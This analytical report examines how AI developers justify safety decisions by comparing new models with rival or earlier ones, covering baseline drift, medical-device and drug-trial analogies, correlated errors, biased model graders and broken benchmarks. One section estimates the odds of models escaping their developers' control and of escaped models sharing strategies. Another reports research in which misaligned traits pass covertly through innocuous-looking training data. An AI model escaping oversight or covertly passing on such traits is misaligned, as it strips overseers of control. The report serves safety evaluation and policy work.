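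The cyber threshold is less firmly fixed. A model is High if it removes "existing bottlenecks" to large-scale cyber operations, but OpenAI doesn't specify the date as of which a bottleneck must exist. If a rival's model has already removed a bottleneck, someone could argue that it no longer exists for M to remove. The framework reduces this ambiguity by listing specific abilities, such as automating a whole attack on a reasonably well-defended target.

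### The case for lowering safeguards to match a rival

Companies argue that one developer's safeguards achieve little once attackers can get the same ability elsewhere. In its 2025 policy, Anthropic described its own contribution to the risk in such a case as small. Google DeepMind wrote that some safeguards lose much of their social value unless the whole industry adopts them.

The argument is strongest when the rival's model is open-weight, because nobody can recall it or monitor its users. A strict filter on M might then mainly hinder legitimate users, such as security staff searching their own systems for flaws, while attackers download the other model. The filter does more good before an equally capable open-weight model appears. AISI estimates that open-weight models trail the frontier by four to seven months in hacking, which suggests how long that period lasts.

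Williams and colleagues suspect that another reason is fear of a competitive disadvantage, although none of the frameworks mentions it. OpenAI has since written, in *People must remain in control of the future* (November 2026), that pausing the training of its most capable models in September had put it at a real competitive disadvantage. It called for shared standards so that more cautious developers would not fall behind.

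In the same statement, OpenAI wrote that it increasingly made important safety decisions without knowing whether other labs had comparable standards. It is therefore doubtful that the company could often meet its own requirement of rigorous confirmation.

### Three things a company would have to establish

Williams and colleagues divide the justification for lowering safeguards into three steps. The company must show that the rival's model has passed a capability threshold, that the rival lacks equivalent safeguards, and that lowering its own safeguards would not meaningfully increase the total risk. None of the frameworks explains how to do this.

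A company may find the capability step difficult even for its own model. Anthropic, for example, released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections before it had determined whether the model needed them. For a rival's model, a company may have to rely on published scores from tests run under different conditions, or on marketing that exaggerates the model's ability. Companies can also test each other's models, as OpenAI and Anthropic have done, and government institutes publish independent results for some open-weight models.

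The safeguards are harder to assess from outside. A developer may keep them secret so that attackers cannot plan around them, and some, such as checks on customers before they get access, cannot be detected from a model's answers. Different techniques can also give equal protection. Williams and colleagues add that companies seem to lack rigorous ways to judge even their own safeguards, and that bias may lead them to overrate their own and underrate a competitor's.

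Even a company that knew everything about the rival's model would have to show that total risk stays the same. For misuse, Williams and colleagues give three conditions, which they do not present as complete.

The first is that attackers know about the rival's model and what it can do. They may just use the best-known product, and if that is M, weakening M's safeguards helps people who would never have found the alternative. The second is that attackers can switch easily. They usually can, but running an open-weight model may require hardware and skills that a user of an ordinary chatbot lacks. The third is that attackers gain nothing by combining the two models. Williams and colleagues think this is unlikely, because models have different strengths. One might be better at planning an attack and the other at writing the code.

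A small failure of the switching condition can matter. In an invented example, 1,000 people try to use M for an attack, and M's safeguards stop 500 of them. Of those 500, 400 switch to the rival's equally capable model and 100 give up. If the company removes the safeguards, those 100 continue, and the number of assisted attackers rises 11 per cent, from 900 to 1,000. The safeguards were preventing a substantial number of attempts even though four out of five blocked attackers had an alternative. The company's decision depends on whether it considers an 11 per cent increase meaningful.

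### Accidents and loss of control

The case for matching a rival is much weaker for accidents, because the people harmed are ordinary users of whichever product they happen to have, not people looking for the most dangerous model. Williams and colleagues cite harmful health advice, assistance with suicide, and worsening mental illness as examples.

Suppose a careless rival has 10 million users and its model seriously harms one in a million of them each year. M has 100 million users and better safeguards, so it harms one in 10 million. Each model causes ten cases of serious harm a year, 20 in total. If the company lowers M's safeguards to the rival's level, M causes 100 cases and the total rises more than fivefold, to 110, even though M is still "no riskier than" the rival's model for any individual user.

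The risk of losing control also grows with each deployment. If two models each have an independent 1 per cent chance of escaping their developers' control, the probability that at least one escapes is 1 − 0.99², or almost 2 per cent. For twenty such models it is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18 per cent. The increase would be smaller if the same flaw caused all the escapes. Williams and colleagues also consider the worse possibility that several escaped models amplify one another's harmful behaviour or exchange code and strategies.

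Other industries rarely accept this kind of argument. Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an airline persuading a regulator to relax its safety measures because a competitor has caused more deaths. They find a partial parallel in biological research, where one more laboratory working with a virus that many others already hold may add relatively little risk, but that work is strictly regulated.

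Courts may also reject the argument that the harm would have happened anyway. Williams and colleagues describe a worker who developed cancer after working at five asbestos mines, when exposure at any two would have caused it. Each mine's operator could truthfully argue that the worker would have fallen ill without exposure at that mine, but courts in some jurisdictions would still hold all five liable. A developer that introduces a safeguard and later removes it because of a competitor would also struggle to claim that the danger was unforeseeable.

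### Two baselines for the same model

Companies can disagree about a model's marginal risk even when they agree on all the facts, because they use different baselines. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* (Alaga and Chen, 2025) describes two kinds. A pre-AI baseline is a world without modern AI systems, such as one with only the technology of 2023. A post-AI baseline includes the most risk-enabling models already available. Alaga and Chen found that developers did not consistently specify which baseline they used.

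Suppose that out of every 10,000 novices who try to make a particular weapon, 10 succeed with pre-AI tools, 50 with the best model already on the market, and 51 with M. M makes success about five times as likely compared with the pre-AI baseline, and 2 per cent more likely compared with the post-AI baseline. The smaller figure estimates what the company would prevent by withholding M if everyone could still use the other model, while the larger one shows how much the danger has grown from the pre-AI level.

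A post-AI baseline rises whenever someone releases a riskier model. Suppose a rule lets each release add 2 per cent to the risk of the last. After n releases, the risk has grown from r₀ to

rₙ = r₀ × 1.02ⁿ

| Releases | Increase over the previous model | Increase over the fixed starting point |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 2% |
| 5 | 2% | 10% |
| 10 | 2% | 22% |
| 20 | 2% | 49% |
| 35 | 2% | 100% |

If each release adds 2 per cent to the risk of the one before, the risk will be 49 per cent higher after twenty releases, though no developer will have reported an increase of more than 2 per cent. Twenty releases could happen quickly, since Google alone released five Flash models between May and September 2026. The 2 per cent figure is illustrative. Some releases will add less, and better safeguards can reduce the risk, but such a rule does not require the reductions to offset the increases.

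Tests are also poor at detecting small increases. If the previous model scores 50 per cent and an evaluator wants to show that M is less than one point stronger, the equivalence test described earlier needs about 31,000 questions for each model, under the same assumptions. If each release scored 2 per cent higher than the one before, twenty releases would raise the score from 50 to about 74 per cent, and a test with 100 questions would usually reveal the difference. A fixed comparator therefore makes drift easier to measure, as well as easier to see in a report.

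Williams and colleagues call this gradual accumulation a "boiling frog" effect, and distinguish it from a sudden race to the bottom, in which one company abandons its safeguards and the others quickly follow. A condition like OpenAI's promise to remain more protective than the other developer slows the race but does little about the gradual effect, because every small step can satisfy the condition.

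### Chains of medical devices

The United States has used chains of comparisons for medical devices since 1976. Under the 510(k) route, named after a section of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, a manufacturer shows the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that its device is "substantially equivalent" to a predicate, a device already legally on the market. The two devices must have the same intended use. If their technology differs, the differences must not raise different questions of safety and effectiveness, and the manufacturer must show that the new device is as safe and effective as the predicate. Once the FDA clears the device, another manufacturer can use it as a predicate.

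Congress let manufacturers use devices already on sale in 1976 as baselines for clearing new ones, although nobody had systematically assessed the older devices. The EU's code of practice makes a similar allowance for AI models released before its publication. In *Medical Devices and the Public's Health* (2011), the Institute of Medicine, which advises the US government, concluded that clearance generally showed that a device was similar to an older one, rather than safe and effective. It recommended replacing this clearance process, but the FDA kept it.

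The chains can become long. *The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip Implant* (Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg, 2013) traced the predicates of DePuy's ASR XL hip implant back more than five decades and found 95 devices. The FDA had cleared the implant without a clinical trial, and DePuy recalled it in 2010 after unusually many patients needed a second operation.

AI devices also have predicate chains. *FDA-cleared artificial intelligence and machine learning-based medical devices and their 510(k) predicate networks* (Muehlematter, Bluethgen and Vokinger, 2023) covers devices cleared between 2019 and 2021. More than a third had an immediate predicate that did not use AI. The AI's task changed frequently along the chain, especially in radiology, which the researchers considered a safety concern. They found only a few recalls that might have involved the AI components. This is some reassurance,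 though a doctor who misses a tumour may never learn that the software contributed.

Mistakes about a predicate can also affect the devices that follow it. Kadakia, Dhruva and colleagues (2023), in *Use of Recalled Devices in New Device Authorizations Under the US Food and Drug Administration's 510(k) Pathway and Risk of Subsequent Recalls*, found that devices whose predicates had undergone the most serious class of recall were about six times as likely to undergo such a recall themselves. The association is what one would expect if comparison with a predicate had passed on its flaws, but it does not prove that this happened.

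The 510(k) route is mainly for devices of low or moderate risk, and most of the highest-risk devices need direct evidence that they are safe and effective. By contrast, OpenAI's clause on rivals applies only when models have reached the High or Critical level.

### Biocreep in drug trials

Drug researchers face a similar problem with non-inferiority trials, which they use when giving patients a placebo would be unethical. They compare a new drug with an existing one and accept it if they can show convincingly that it is worse by less than a set margin. The danger is biocreep, in which each accepted drug becomes the comparator for the next and the benefit over a placebo gradually disappears. If the original drug cures 70 per cent of patients, a placebo cures 60 per cent, and each new drug is two percentage points worse than the last, the fifth new drug will be no better than the placebo.

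A proper statistical test makes this sequence very unlikely. If the margin is two points and the test has at most a 5 per cent chance of wrongly passing a drug that is two points worse, the chance that five such drugs all pass is at most 0.05⁵, about three in ten million. Smaller declines pass more easily but take longer to add up. Everson-Stewart and Emerson (2010), in *Bio-creep in non-inferiority clinical trials*, simulated series of trials and found biocreep rare except when the "constancy assumption" failed. This is the assumption that the comparator works as well in the new trial as it did in the trials that established its benefit. It fails for an antibiotic, for example, when bacteria become resistant.

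This result gives AI developers only limited reassurance, because their comparisons seldom include a formal equivalence test and they can't safely assume that a reference model's risk stays constant. The risk can rise after the model is assessed, as attackers discover new jailbreaks and connect the model to better tools. Declines between successive drugs are also usually accidental, since researchers are trying to make each drug at least as good as the last, whereas AI companies deliberately make each model more capable, which often makes it more dangerous.

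Drug trials also tie the comparison to a fixed baseline. Researchers usually base the margin on how much better the existing drug was than a placebo, so that the new drug keeps a good part of that advantage. An AI developer could likewise base its margin on the model's distance from a capability threshold, instead of allowing the same percentage at every step.

### Fixed baselines, ceilings and withdrawal

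A fixed baseline is the easiest remedy to adopt, because a company can adopt one alone. It can keep an old model and its test results, run the same tests on each new model, and report the total change since the old model alongside the change since the last release. Alaga and Chen recommend that developers at least clarify which baseline they use. OpenAI's use of a 2021 baseline for biology shows that a large company can commit to a fixed date.

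However, a fixed baseline only shows how much risk has accumulated, and someone still has to decide how much is acceptable. The baseline also becomes less informative over time. Once every leading model gives novices far more help than the tools of 2021 did, the comparison no longer distinguishes between them, and developers need further fixed thresholds. Measuring each model against 2021 also doesn't show the combined risk from all the models in use, which matters most for accidents and loss of control.

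A ceiling on total risk would limit the accumulation. If regulators set it at 10 per cent above the starting level, four releases that each raised risk by 2 per cent would bring the total increase to 8.2 per cent, and a fifth would bring it to 10.4 per cent, exceeding the ceiling. The fifth developer would reasonably object that its model added no more than anyone else's. Regulators would need a way to divide the allowance, for example by requiring earlier developers to strengthen their safeguards before anyone else could add risk. They would also have to estimate absolute risk, which developers avoid by comparing models.

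Shared capability thresholds are a more practical substitute, because they apply to every developer regardless of what rivals have released. OpenAI proposed a version of this in November 2026. Developers would have to show sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold, which OpenAI would define partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Perplexity makes general ability easy to compare but reveals little about a particular danger, so OpenAI would combine it with other evaluations. It also proposed a limit on how far AI may surpass people, which could change as safety techniques and human abilities improve. Without a fixed record of each change, that limit could drift in the same way as a post-AI baseline.

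Withdrawing weak references corrects mistakes but does not limit small increases. US law bars manufacturers from using a predicate that the FDA has removed from the market on its own initiative, or that a court has found adulterated or misbranded. A manufacturer's voluntary recall does not automatically disqualify a predicate. The EU's code gives a company six months to replace a lost reference or complete the assessment it skipped.

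When a reference model is withdrawn, the models that relied on it must also be reconsidered. If the third model in a chain of twenty turns out to be dangerous, the justification for the next seventeen is in doubt, and regulators can find those models only if developers have recorded every comparison. The FDA's public clearance documents usually name the predicate, so researchers could reconstruct the device chains.

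An open-weight model cannot be withdrawn from people who have already downloaded it, so an accurate post-AI baseline has to include it. Regulators can still refuse to let a company cite it as a reason for weaker safeguards, just as STRMTG does not let an operator open a new line on the grounds that it is equivalent to an unsatisfactory one. This refusal may leave in place safeguards that hinder legitimate users but no longer stop many attackers. It is easiest to justify for accidents and loss of control, where another company's unsafe model does not make M's safeguards any less useful.

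## Comparators that share training data, weights or developers

Developers often compare a new model with another of their own, as Google did with its Flash models and OpenAI with gpt-oss. Such models may share weights, training data or methods. Even competing companies train their models on much of the same public text.

If R and M share a lineage, a sound judgement about R is easier to extend to M, because M is less likely to differ from R in an untested way. But M is also more likely to have any flaw that the tests missed in R, so the developer's two reassuring results amount to only one independent check.

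### How models become related

Models become related in at least five ways, and two models may be related in several of them at once.

| What the models share | What a model takes from it | How it can mislead a comparison |
|---|---|---|
| A base model, whose weights a developer trains further | Knowledge, abilities and hidden flaws | A flaw in the base can survive in both models |
| Text from the web | The same facts, gaps and popular mistakes | Both models can be wrong about the same subjects |
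| Distillation, with one model as the other's teacher | The teacher's answers, including wrong ones | The new model can match its teacher on the topics covered in training and differ elsewhere |
| One developer's training methods | Similar habits in refusing requests, using tools and expressing confidence | A weakness in the method can affect models with separate weights |
| Synthetic data, meaning text or exercises that a model wrote | The range of the model that wrote them | Neither model practises what the writer left out |

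Distillation is a kind of training on synthetic data in which the developer wants the new model to imitate the old one. Developers also use models just to write exercises, as OpenAI did with o3 when it retrained gpt-oss.

Li, Sarna and Lin (2025) studied some of these effects on a small scale in *Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models*. They trained several kinds of model to predict California house prices from the same data and found that the errors of every pair were positively correlated. They then built eight versions of one model, each lacking a different piece of information about the houses, and found moderate to strong correlations among all eight.

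Li and colleagues also trained eight language models to classify financial news as positive, negative or neutral. Correlated errors were more widespread among these models than among the image classifiers they tested. They attribute this to the language models' shared design. But the models had probably also learned from much of the same web text, and the experiment cannot separate the two causes.

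The evidence on shared base models is weaker. Li and colleagues adapted the same base models to different tasks and found that a base that produced few errors on one task tended to produce few on the others. But each task had its own questions, so the result does not show that models built on the same base make the same mistakes. The models and datasets were also small and old by current standards.

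### What happens when both models are wrong

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared far more models, using three sets of answers. The largest set came from a leaderboard run by Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. Another came from Stanford University's Helm leaderboard. For the third, the team asked 20 models to rate how well 60 résumés fitted 30 job descriptions.

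Two accurate models will often agree because both are right. To avoid counting this as similarity, Kim and colleagues measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer on multiple-choice questions that both got wrong. Helm's questions have three wrong options each, so two models choosing among them at random would agree a third of the time. Most of the Hugging Face questions have nine wrong options, and random agreement there is 12.7 per cent.

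For the résumés, the team rated 450 of the 1,800 pairings by hand and treated the difference between a model's rating and the human rating as the model's error. It then measured how strongly the models' errors were correlated.

| | Hugging Face | Helm | Résumés |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | 349 | 71 | 20 |
| Items per model | 12,032 questions | 14,042 questions | 1,800 pairings |
| Agreement expected at random | 12.7% | 33.3% | – |
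| Average agreement when both models are wrong | 42.3% | 60% | – |
| Effect of having the same company | +6.6 points | +2.2 points | +0.02 in correlation, not significant |
| Effect of having the same architecture | +7.6 points | not estimated | not estimated |
| Effect if both models are one standard deviation more accurate than average | +5.0 points | +13.6 points | +0.09 in correlation |

On average, pairs of models agreed more than three times as often as they would by chance on Hugging Face, and nearly twice as often on Helm. Every pair on Hugging Face agreed more often than chance, as did 97.5 per cent of pairs on Helm. On the résumés, the errors of a typical pair of models from different companies had a correlation of about 0.65.

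The effects in the table come from a regression, which estimates how much each characteristic matters while holding the others constant. The accuracy row is the sum of three terms, one for each model's accuracy and one for their combination. Models of similar size also agreed more on Hugging Face. The regression leaves much of the variation in agreement unexplained, accounting for 34 per cent of it on Hugging Face, 61 per cent on Helm and 42 per cent on the résumés. Its margins of error are probably too narrow, because the 60,726 pairs on Hugging Face come from only 349 models.

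Kim and colleagues also simulated employers who each interview the quarter of applicants that a language model ranks highest. If 20 employers chose independently, only 0.3 per cent of applicants would get no interview. When each employer used a randomly chosen model, about 20 per cent got none. Some of those applicants may have been unsuitable for the job and correctly ranked low. But an applicant whom one model misjudged had a much smaller chance of a fair assessment elsewhere than the number of employers suggests.

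### Why a different developer does not guarantee independence

The Helm results suggest that choosing a comparator from another company helps only a little with this problem. According to the regression, two models of average accuracy from the same company choose the same wrong answer about 62 per cent of the time, whereas two models from different companies, each one standard deviation more accurate than average, do so about 74 per cent of the time.

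Companies mostly make safety claims about their best models and compare them with other good models, and these are the models whose mistakes are most alike. A company that compares its model with a competitor's leading model avoids shared weights and staff, but the two models may still share most of their errors.

The reason for the trend is uncertain. As models improve, they stop making easy mistakes, and those that remain may be ones their common sources encourage. Kim and colleagues point out that some wrong answers are closer to being right, so better models may choose them more often. Errors in a benchmark's answer key would also make good models appear to fail together, but those apparent failures would reflect a flaw in the test rather than false beliefs the models share.

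Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend with a different measure, which they call CAPA. It compares how often two models agree with how often they would agree by chance, given their accuracy:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two models each answer 80 per cent of a set of four-option questions correctly. If they were independent, both would be right on 64 per cent and they would choose the same wrong answer on another 1.3 per cent (0.2 × 0.2 ÷ 3), so they would agree on 65.3 per cent. If they actually agree on 83 per cent, κ is (0.83 − 0.653) / (1 − 0.653), or about 0.51. A κ of 0 means they agree no more than independent models would, and 1 means they always agree. The full measure also uses the probability each model assigns to every option, so it can distinguish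 a confident answer from a near guess.

Goel and colleagues divided 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with others in its group from different developers. More accurate models made more similar mistakes, and question difficulty explained little of this trend. Excluding models from the same developer removes the most obvious shared origins, but not all of them, because one company can train a model on another's outputs.

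Goel and colleagues took their answers from the same Hugging Face leaderboard as Kim and colleagues, so the two studies support each other less than they seem to. This makes the Helm and résumé data valuable as further checks. Both studies rely mainly on multiple-choice questions and on models from 2025 or earlier. Neither measures whether models make the same mistakes in long tasks such as planning a cyberattack.

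Correlated errors do less harm when a developer only wants to rank M and R. If both models fail the same questions because they misread the format, the difference between their scores is still about right. But both scores are too low, which matters if such tests are the evidence that R is below a capability threshold.

### Models as graders

Developers increasingly use language models to grade other models' answers, so similarity between the models can affect the scores. Goel and colleagues had nine models grade the written answers of 39 others without seeing the correct solutions. The graders gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the team controlled for differences in accuracy.

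Qwen2.5-72B marked as correct 71 per cent of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model in the same family, and 67 per cent of those from Meta's Llama-3.1-70B. But on multiple-choice versions of the questions, the Llama model scored 51 per cent and Qwen2.5-7B scored 41. Kim and colleagues found a similar problem when they used one model's answers as the answer key. This method counts a wrong answer as correct whenever the grading model makes the same mistake, which inflates the scores of weaker models, especially those from the grading model's company.

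If M, R and the grader all belong to one family, the grader may be too generous to both M and R without much affecting the difference between their scores. If only R comes from another family, the grader may make M look more capable than R when it is not. This bias works against a developer claiming that M is no more dangerous than R. It works in the developer's favour when the test measures safe behaviour, because a high score then makes M look safer.

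### Forecasting errors across three companies

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) appears to offer stronger evidence that competitors' models make similar errors. Spiro asked OpenAI's GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro to estimate the probability of 568 events, using questions from the forecasting website Metaculus whose outcomes were already known. Each error was the forecast minus the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. The correlation in errors was 0.82 between GPT-4o and Claude, 0.75 between GPT-4o and Gemini, and 0.74 between Claude and Gemini.

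The models may have known some of the answers, because Spiro asked the questions in 2025 and some of the events were from 2019. Spiro flagged the 27.1 per cent of questions that all three models got right with more than 95 per cent certainty as probably leaked. Without those questions the average correlation was 0.78, almost the same as 0.77 with them. The filter misses questions whose answers only one or two of the models knew.

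There is a more serious problem with the measure. Suppose two people answer every question with a random number between 0 and 1, and half the events happen. Their forecasts have nothing to do with each other, but both errors contain the same outcome. The outcome has a variance of 1/4 and each random forecast a variance of 1/12, so the correlation between their errors is

(1/4) / (1/4 + 1/12) = 0.75

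The correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the three models' errors arise partly because nobody can predict some events, and every forecaster is wrong about those events in the same direction. The correlations therefore do not show that the models share many false beliefs. Spiro compares them with typical correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters, but the comparison is informative only if the earlier research also measured errors against yes-or-no outcomes.

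All three models overestimated the probability of events, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average, which is a better sign of a common bias. Spiro suggests that the models may resemble each other because of overlapping web data, similar training on human feedback and similar architecture, but did not test these explanations.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

When a developer trains M on R's outputs, M can acquire R's unwanted traits even if the developer removes every example that shows them. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) found this effect in *Subliminal Learning*. They gave a "teacher" model a preference for owls and had it write sequences of numbers. A "student" model trained on these numbers also came to prefer owls, although the numbers had no apparent connection with them.

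Cloud and colleagues also transmitted misaligned behaviour (behaviour that conflicts with what developers intend) in the same way, through data that looked harmless. They report that the effect occurs only when the teacher and the student share a base model, so models in one company's family are the most exposed. If a developer trains M on the outputs of a model with a different base, M can still copy what those outputs openly contain, but it does not appear to pick up traits through this hidden effect.

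The experiments have limits. Nature Asia's summary of the version published in *Nature* in 2026 notes that the mechanism is unclear and that the chosen traits, such as favourite animals and trees, are simple.

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, dispute how robust the effect is. LoRA, or low-rank adaptation, is a cheap way to train a model further. It leaves the original weights W₀ unchanged and learns a small correction to them:

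W = W₀ + (α/k)BA

B and A are two thin matrices, and α controls the size of the correction. The rank k limits how complicated the correction can be. Nief and colleagues found that traits usually passed best at a middling rank, which was 8 for a love of cats and 64 for a love of eagles. The effect weakened at much higher ranks and disappeared when the team trained all of the model's weights.

The effect also depended on the system prompt, the standing instructions given to a model before a conversation. After one round of training, a Qwen model mentioned wolves in 50.4 per cent of its answers about favourite animals with the system prompt used in training, and in 12.9 per cent with an empty one. Before the training, the figure was 8.9 per cent. The effect appeared in Qwen and Gemma models but not in Llama 3.1.

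These results make subliminal learning a less likely way for a model to acquire dangerous traits by accident, but Nief and colleagues tested only preferences in small open-weight models. Cloud and colleagues had also found the effect in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, and OpenAI does not disclose how its service fine-tunes them. The dependence on prompts also makes testing harder. If M has inherited a trait that appears only under the system prompt used in training, a test with a different prompt could miss it.

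### Family ties in the gpt-oss comparison

The comparison in OpenAI's study of gpt-oss involves several of these ties. One is that OpenAI also built o3, the main reference model.

OpenAI also used o3 to produce some of the training material. Wallace and colleagues wanted to improve gpt-oss's ability to find mistakes in laboratory procedures, the task on which it was furthest behind human experts. They had o3 insert errors into procedures from the internet and trained gpt-oss to identify them. Even then, gpt-oss did not match the experts. The model may lack the ability, or o3 may have invented errors unlike those that occur in real laboratories. In the second case, an attacker with more realistic examples could train gpt-oss to a higher level than OpenAI did.

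For the hacking tests, OpenAI tried training gpt-oss on successful solutions by a precursor of o3, but this did not improve its scores. OpenAI also had o3 list the websites that contained solutions to the hacking problems, then used the list to block those sites. If o3 missed a site, gpt-oss could have copied an answer and scored too high, which would have made OpenAI's conclusion harder to reach. OpenAI found no cases of this.

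OpenAI's GPT-4o graded the short answers in the test on mistakes in laboratory procedures. If it favoured models like itself, it would have raised the scores of gpt-oss and o3 relative to those of the Chinese models, exaggerating gpt-oss's lead over its open-weight rivals. Such a bias would therefore not explain OpenAI's finding that the lead was small. If GPT-4o was given the correct answers, any bias was probably smaller than in the experiment by Goel and colleagues.

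DeepSeek R1 may appear twice among the rivals. Wallace and colleagues included Perplexity Deep Research, a search product, to estimate how much web browsing could improve an open-weight model. They write that it is "implied to be" based on DeepSeek R1, citing a news article and posts by Perplexity's chief executive from January and February 2025. It was presumably based on an earlier version than R1-0528, the one in the main comparison, which DeepSeek released in May. Perplexity's product is useful for studying the effect of browsing, but counting it as a separate rival would count DeepSeek's work twice.

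The other two open-weight rivals, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, came from different companies, so they are better additional comparators than Perplexity's product. However, the results on accurate models suggest that their errors may still resemble DeepSeek's.

Two parts of the biology evidence depend less on OpenAI's own models: the questions about failed experiments, which human experts wrote, and SecureBio's four tests. The retrained gpt-oss did not clearly beat o3 on either. The ties in the training data therefore cannot explain the whole result, though they may have lowered gpt-oss's scores on these tests too.

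OpenAI itself made the judgement about o3, however, so outside questions do not make that judgement independent. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's Safety Advisory Group also reviewed the gpt-oss tests and concluded that the model did not reach High. If the company misunderstands where the threshold lies, it could make the same mistake about both models.

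### How to establish a model's lineage

The simplest evidence that two models are related is a statement from the person who uploaded one of them. On Hugging Face, uploaders can name the model they started from, and the site uses these statements to build a family tree. The trees are useful but incomplete, because uploaders can leave the field empty or fill it in wrongly. They also track only where a model's starting weights came from, so they don't show whether its training data was generated by other models.

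If the weights of both models are available, an evaluator can compare them. Developers normally start training from random weights, so two models trained separately end up with very different weights even if they learned from the same text. A model adapted from another usually keeps weights close to the original's. Similar weights are therefore strong evidence of a common base, although extensive further training can reduce the similarity, and someone can hide it by reordering the model's internal units without changing its answers. The method also cannot detect distillation, because one model can learn from another's answers without using its weights.

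An evaluator without the weights can look for unusual agreement in the models' answers. Suppose M agrees with a suspected parent more often than with any of 99 unrelated models. If the suspect were also unrelated, it would have a 1 in 100 chance of coming first, assuming it does not stand out for some other reason. Accurate models agree more with one another, so the 99 controls have to be about as accurate as the suspect. Testing more suspects also makes a false match more likely. An evaluator who tests 50 unrelated suspects at this 1 per cent level, with independent results, has about a 40 per cent chance of wrongly identifying at least one as a parent.

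Two pairs of models that Kim and colleagues found on Helm show that agreement can reveal a similarity between models but not its cause. Two of Meta's Llama models chose the same wrong answer 97 per cent of the time, which is unsurprising because Meta had based one on the other. Google's text-unicorn and the company Writer's palmyra-x-v3 agreed even more closely. Both were wrong on about 22 per cent of the questions, or roughly 3,100, and their wrong answers differed on only about four of these. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated relationship between the two.

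Chance cannot plausibly explain such a match. One model could be a version of the other, both could derive from a third, or the leaderboard could have recorded one model's answers twice. The answers alone do not reveal which of these happened, but in each case the two sets of results are not independent evidence.

Distillation is harder to establish. A student model may repeat its teacher's rare mistakes, frequent phrases or refusal style, or even identify itself as the teacher. But a model can also learn these patterns from the many chatbot conversations now on the web, without its developer deliberately copying another model. The developer's intention matters little for a safety comparison, because either route can transmit the same errors. The absence of these patterns is weak evidence of independence, since a developer can rewrite the teacher's answers before training on them.

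Outsiders can usually study only a closed model's answers, because the weights are secret and companies rarely publish a full account of the training data or of the models used to generate some of it. Kim and colleagues could not estimate the effect of shared architecture on Helm because many of its models are proprietary and the details were not consistently available. Outsiders may therefore show that two closed models are suspiciously similar, but they can almost never show that the models are unrelated.

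The developer knows much more, at least about its own models. It can state which base model M was built on, which models produced its training data, which ones graded the tests, and whether R belongs to the same family. It may not know the lineage of a rival's model, or how much of its own web data came from other companies' chatbots. A regulator with the power to request information, such as the European Commission, could ask both companies about their models and compare the answers.

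## Comparators measured on the same benchmarks

Even when M and R come from unrelated companies, a developer usually scores both on the same tests, and may also have used those tests to set the capability threshold. A fault in the tests then affects the threshold and the assessments of both models, so comparing them doesn't reveal the fault.

### How a fault drops out of the comparison

Suppose a company gives a written biology quiz to trained biologists, who average 60 per cent, and decides that any model scoring at least that high is dangerous. Model R scored 45 per cent, so the company judged it acceptable. Model M now scores 40 per cent.

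The quiz does not test hands-on skill, such as whether a model can look at a photograph of a failed culture and tell a novice what to do next. The biologists have this skill but got no credit for it, so the 60 per cent mark reflects only their book knowledge. The scores of R and M leave it out too. If M can interpret photographs and R can't, M may be more useful to a novice despite its lower score, and nobody could tell this from the company's three numbers.

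Let a be a model's true ability and b the amount by which the test misstates it. The measured difference between the models is

[a(M) − a(R)] + [b(M) − b(R)]

If b is the same for both models, it cancels out and the test ranks them correctly, but R's score is still wrong by b(R). When the threshold is a score on the same test, the experts' result may have a similar error, which the company can't see either.

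OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified to measure more reliably how well models complete software engineering tasks without help. According to OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), this ability was a key component of the "Medium" risk level for model autonomy in its Preparedness Framework. Eighteen months after the release, OpenAI found that many of the benchmark's hardest problems were broken.

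### Broken questions

In SWE-bench Verified, a model has to fix a bug in real software, and hidden tests check the fix. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 of the 500 problems, those that o3 had not consistently solved in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem, and 59.4 per cent of these were found to have serious faults. Some tests required a specific function name that the problem description never mentioned, and others checked for features that the description did not mention.

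That is about 82 problems, or 16 per cent of the benchmark. If no model could pass them, the highest possible score would be about 84 per cent, and the best models had already reached 80.9. Two models near such a ceiling get similar scores even if one is much better. Broken questions therefore don't simply cancel out. If a share q of the questions is impossible, then

measured difference = (1 − q) × difference on the sound questions

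The smaller difference helps a developer who wants to show that M is no more capable than R.

OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. It later audited SWE-bench Pro too, in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. A review by AI agents and a researcher found 27.4 per cent of the 731 public tasks broken, and a separate review by engineers found 34.1 per cent. OpenAI estimated that about 30 per cent were broken and withdrew its recommendation. It warned that flawed evaluations can misrepresent safety cases.

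The best model had scored 80.3 per cent on these tasks. If 30 per cent of them are broken, it must have passed broken tasks amounting to at least 10 per cent of the benchmark. A model can pass a broken task by guessing an unstated requirement, remembering the answer, or submitting an incomplete repair that a lenient test accepts. Two models with equal scores can therefore have quite different abilities. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and Gemini 3.1 Pro tied on this benchmark at 54.2 per cent in Google's July 2026 figures, but the tie is weaker evidence of equal programming ability than it seems.

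Mathematicians wrote the problems in the mostly private benchmark FrontierMath, but many of these problems were faulty too. An AI-assisted review in May 2026 flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*. In June, Epoch AI corrected 135 of the original 350 problems and removed 12, a total of 42 per cent, according to the changelog in its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*.

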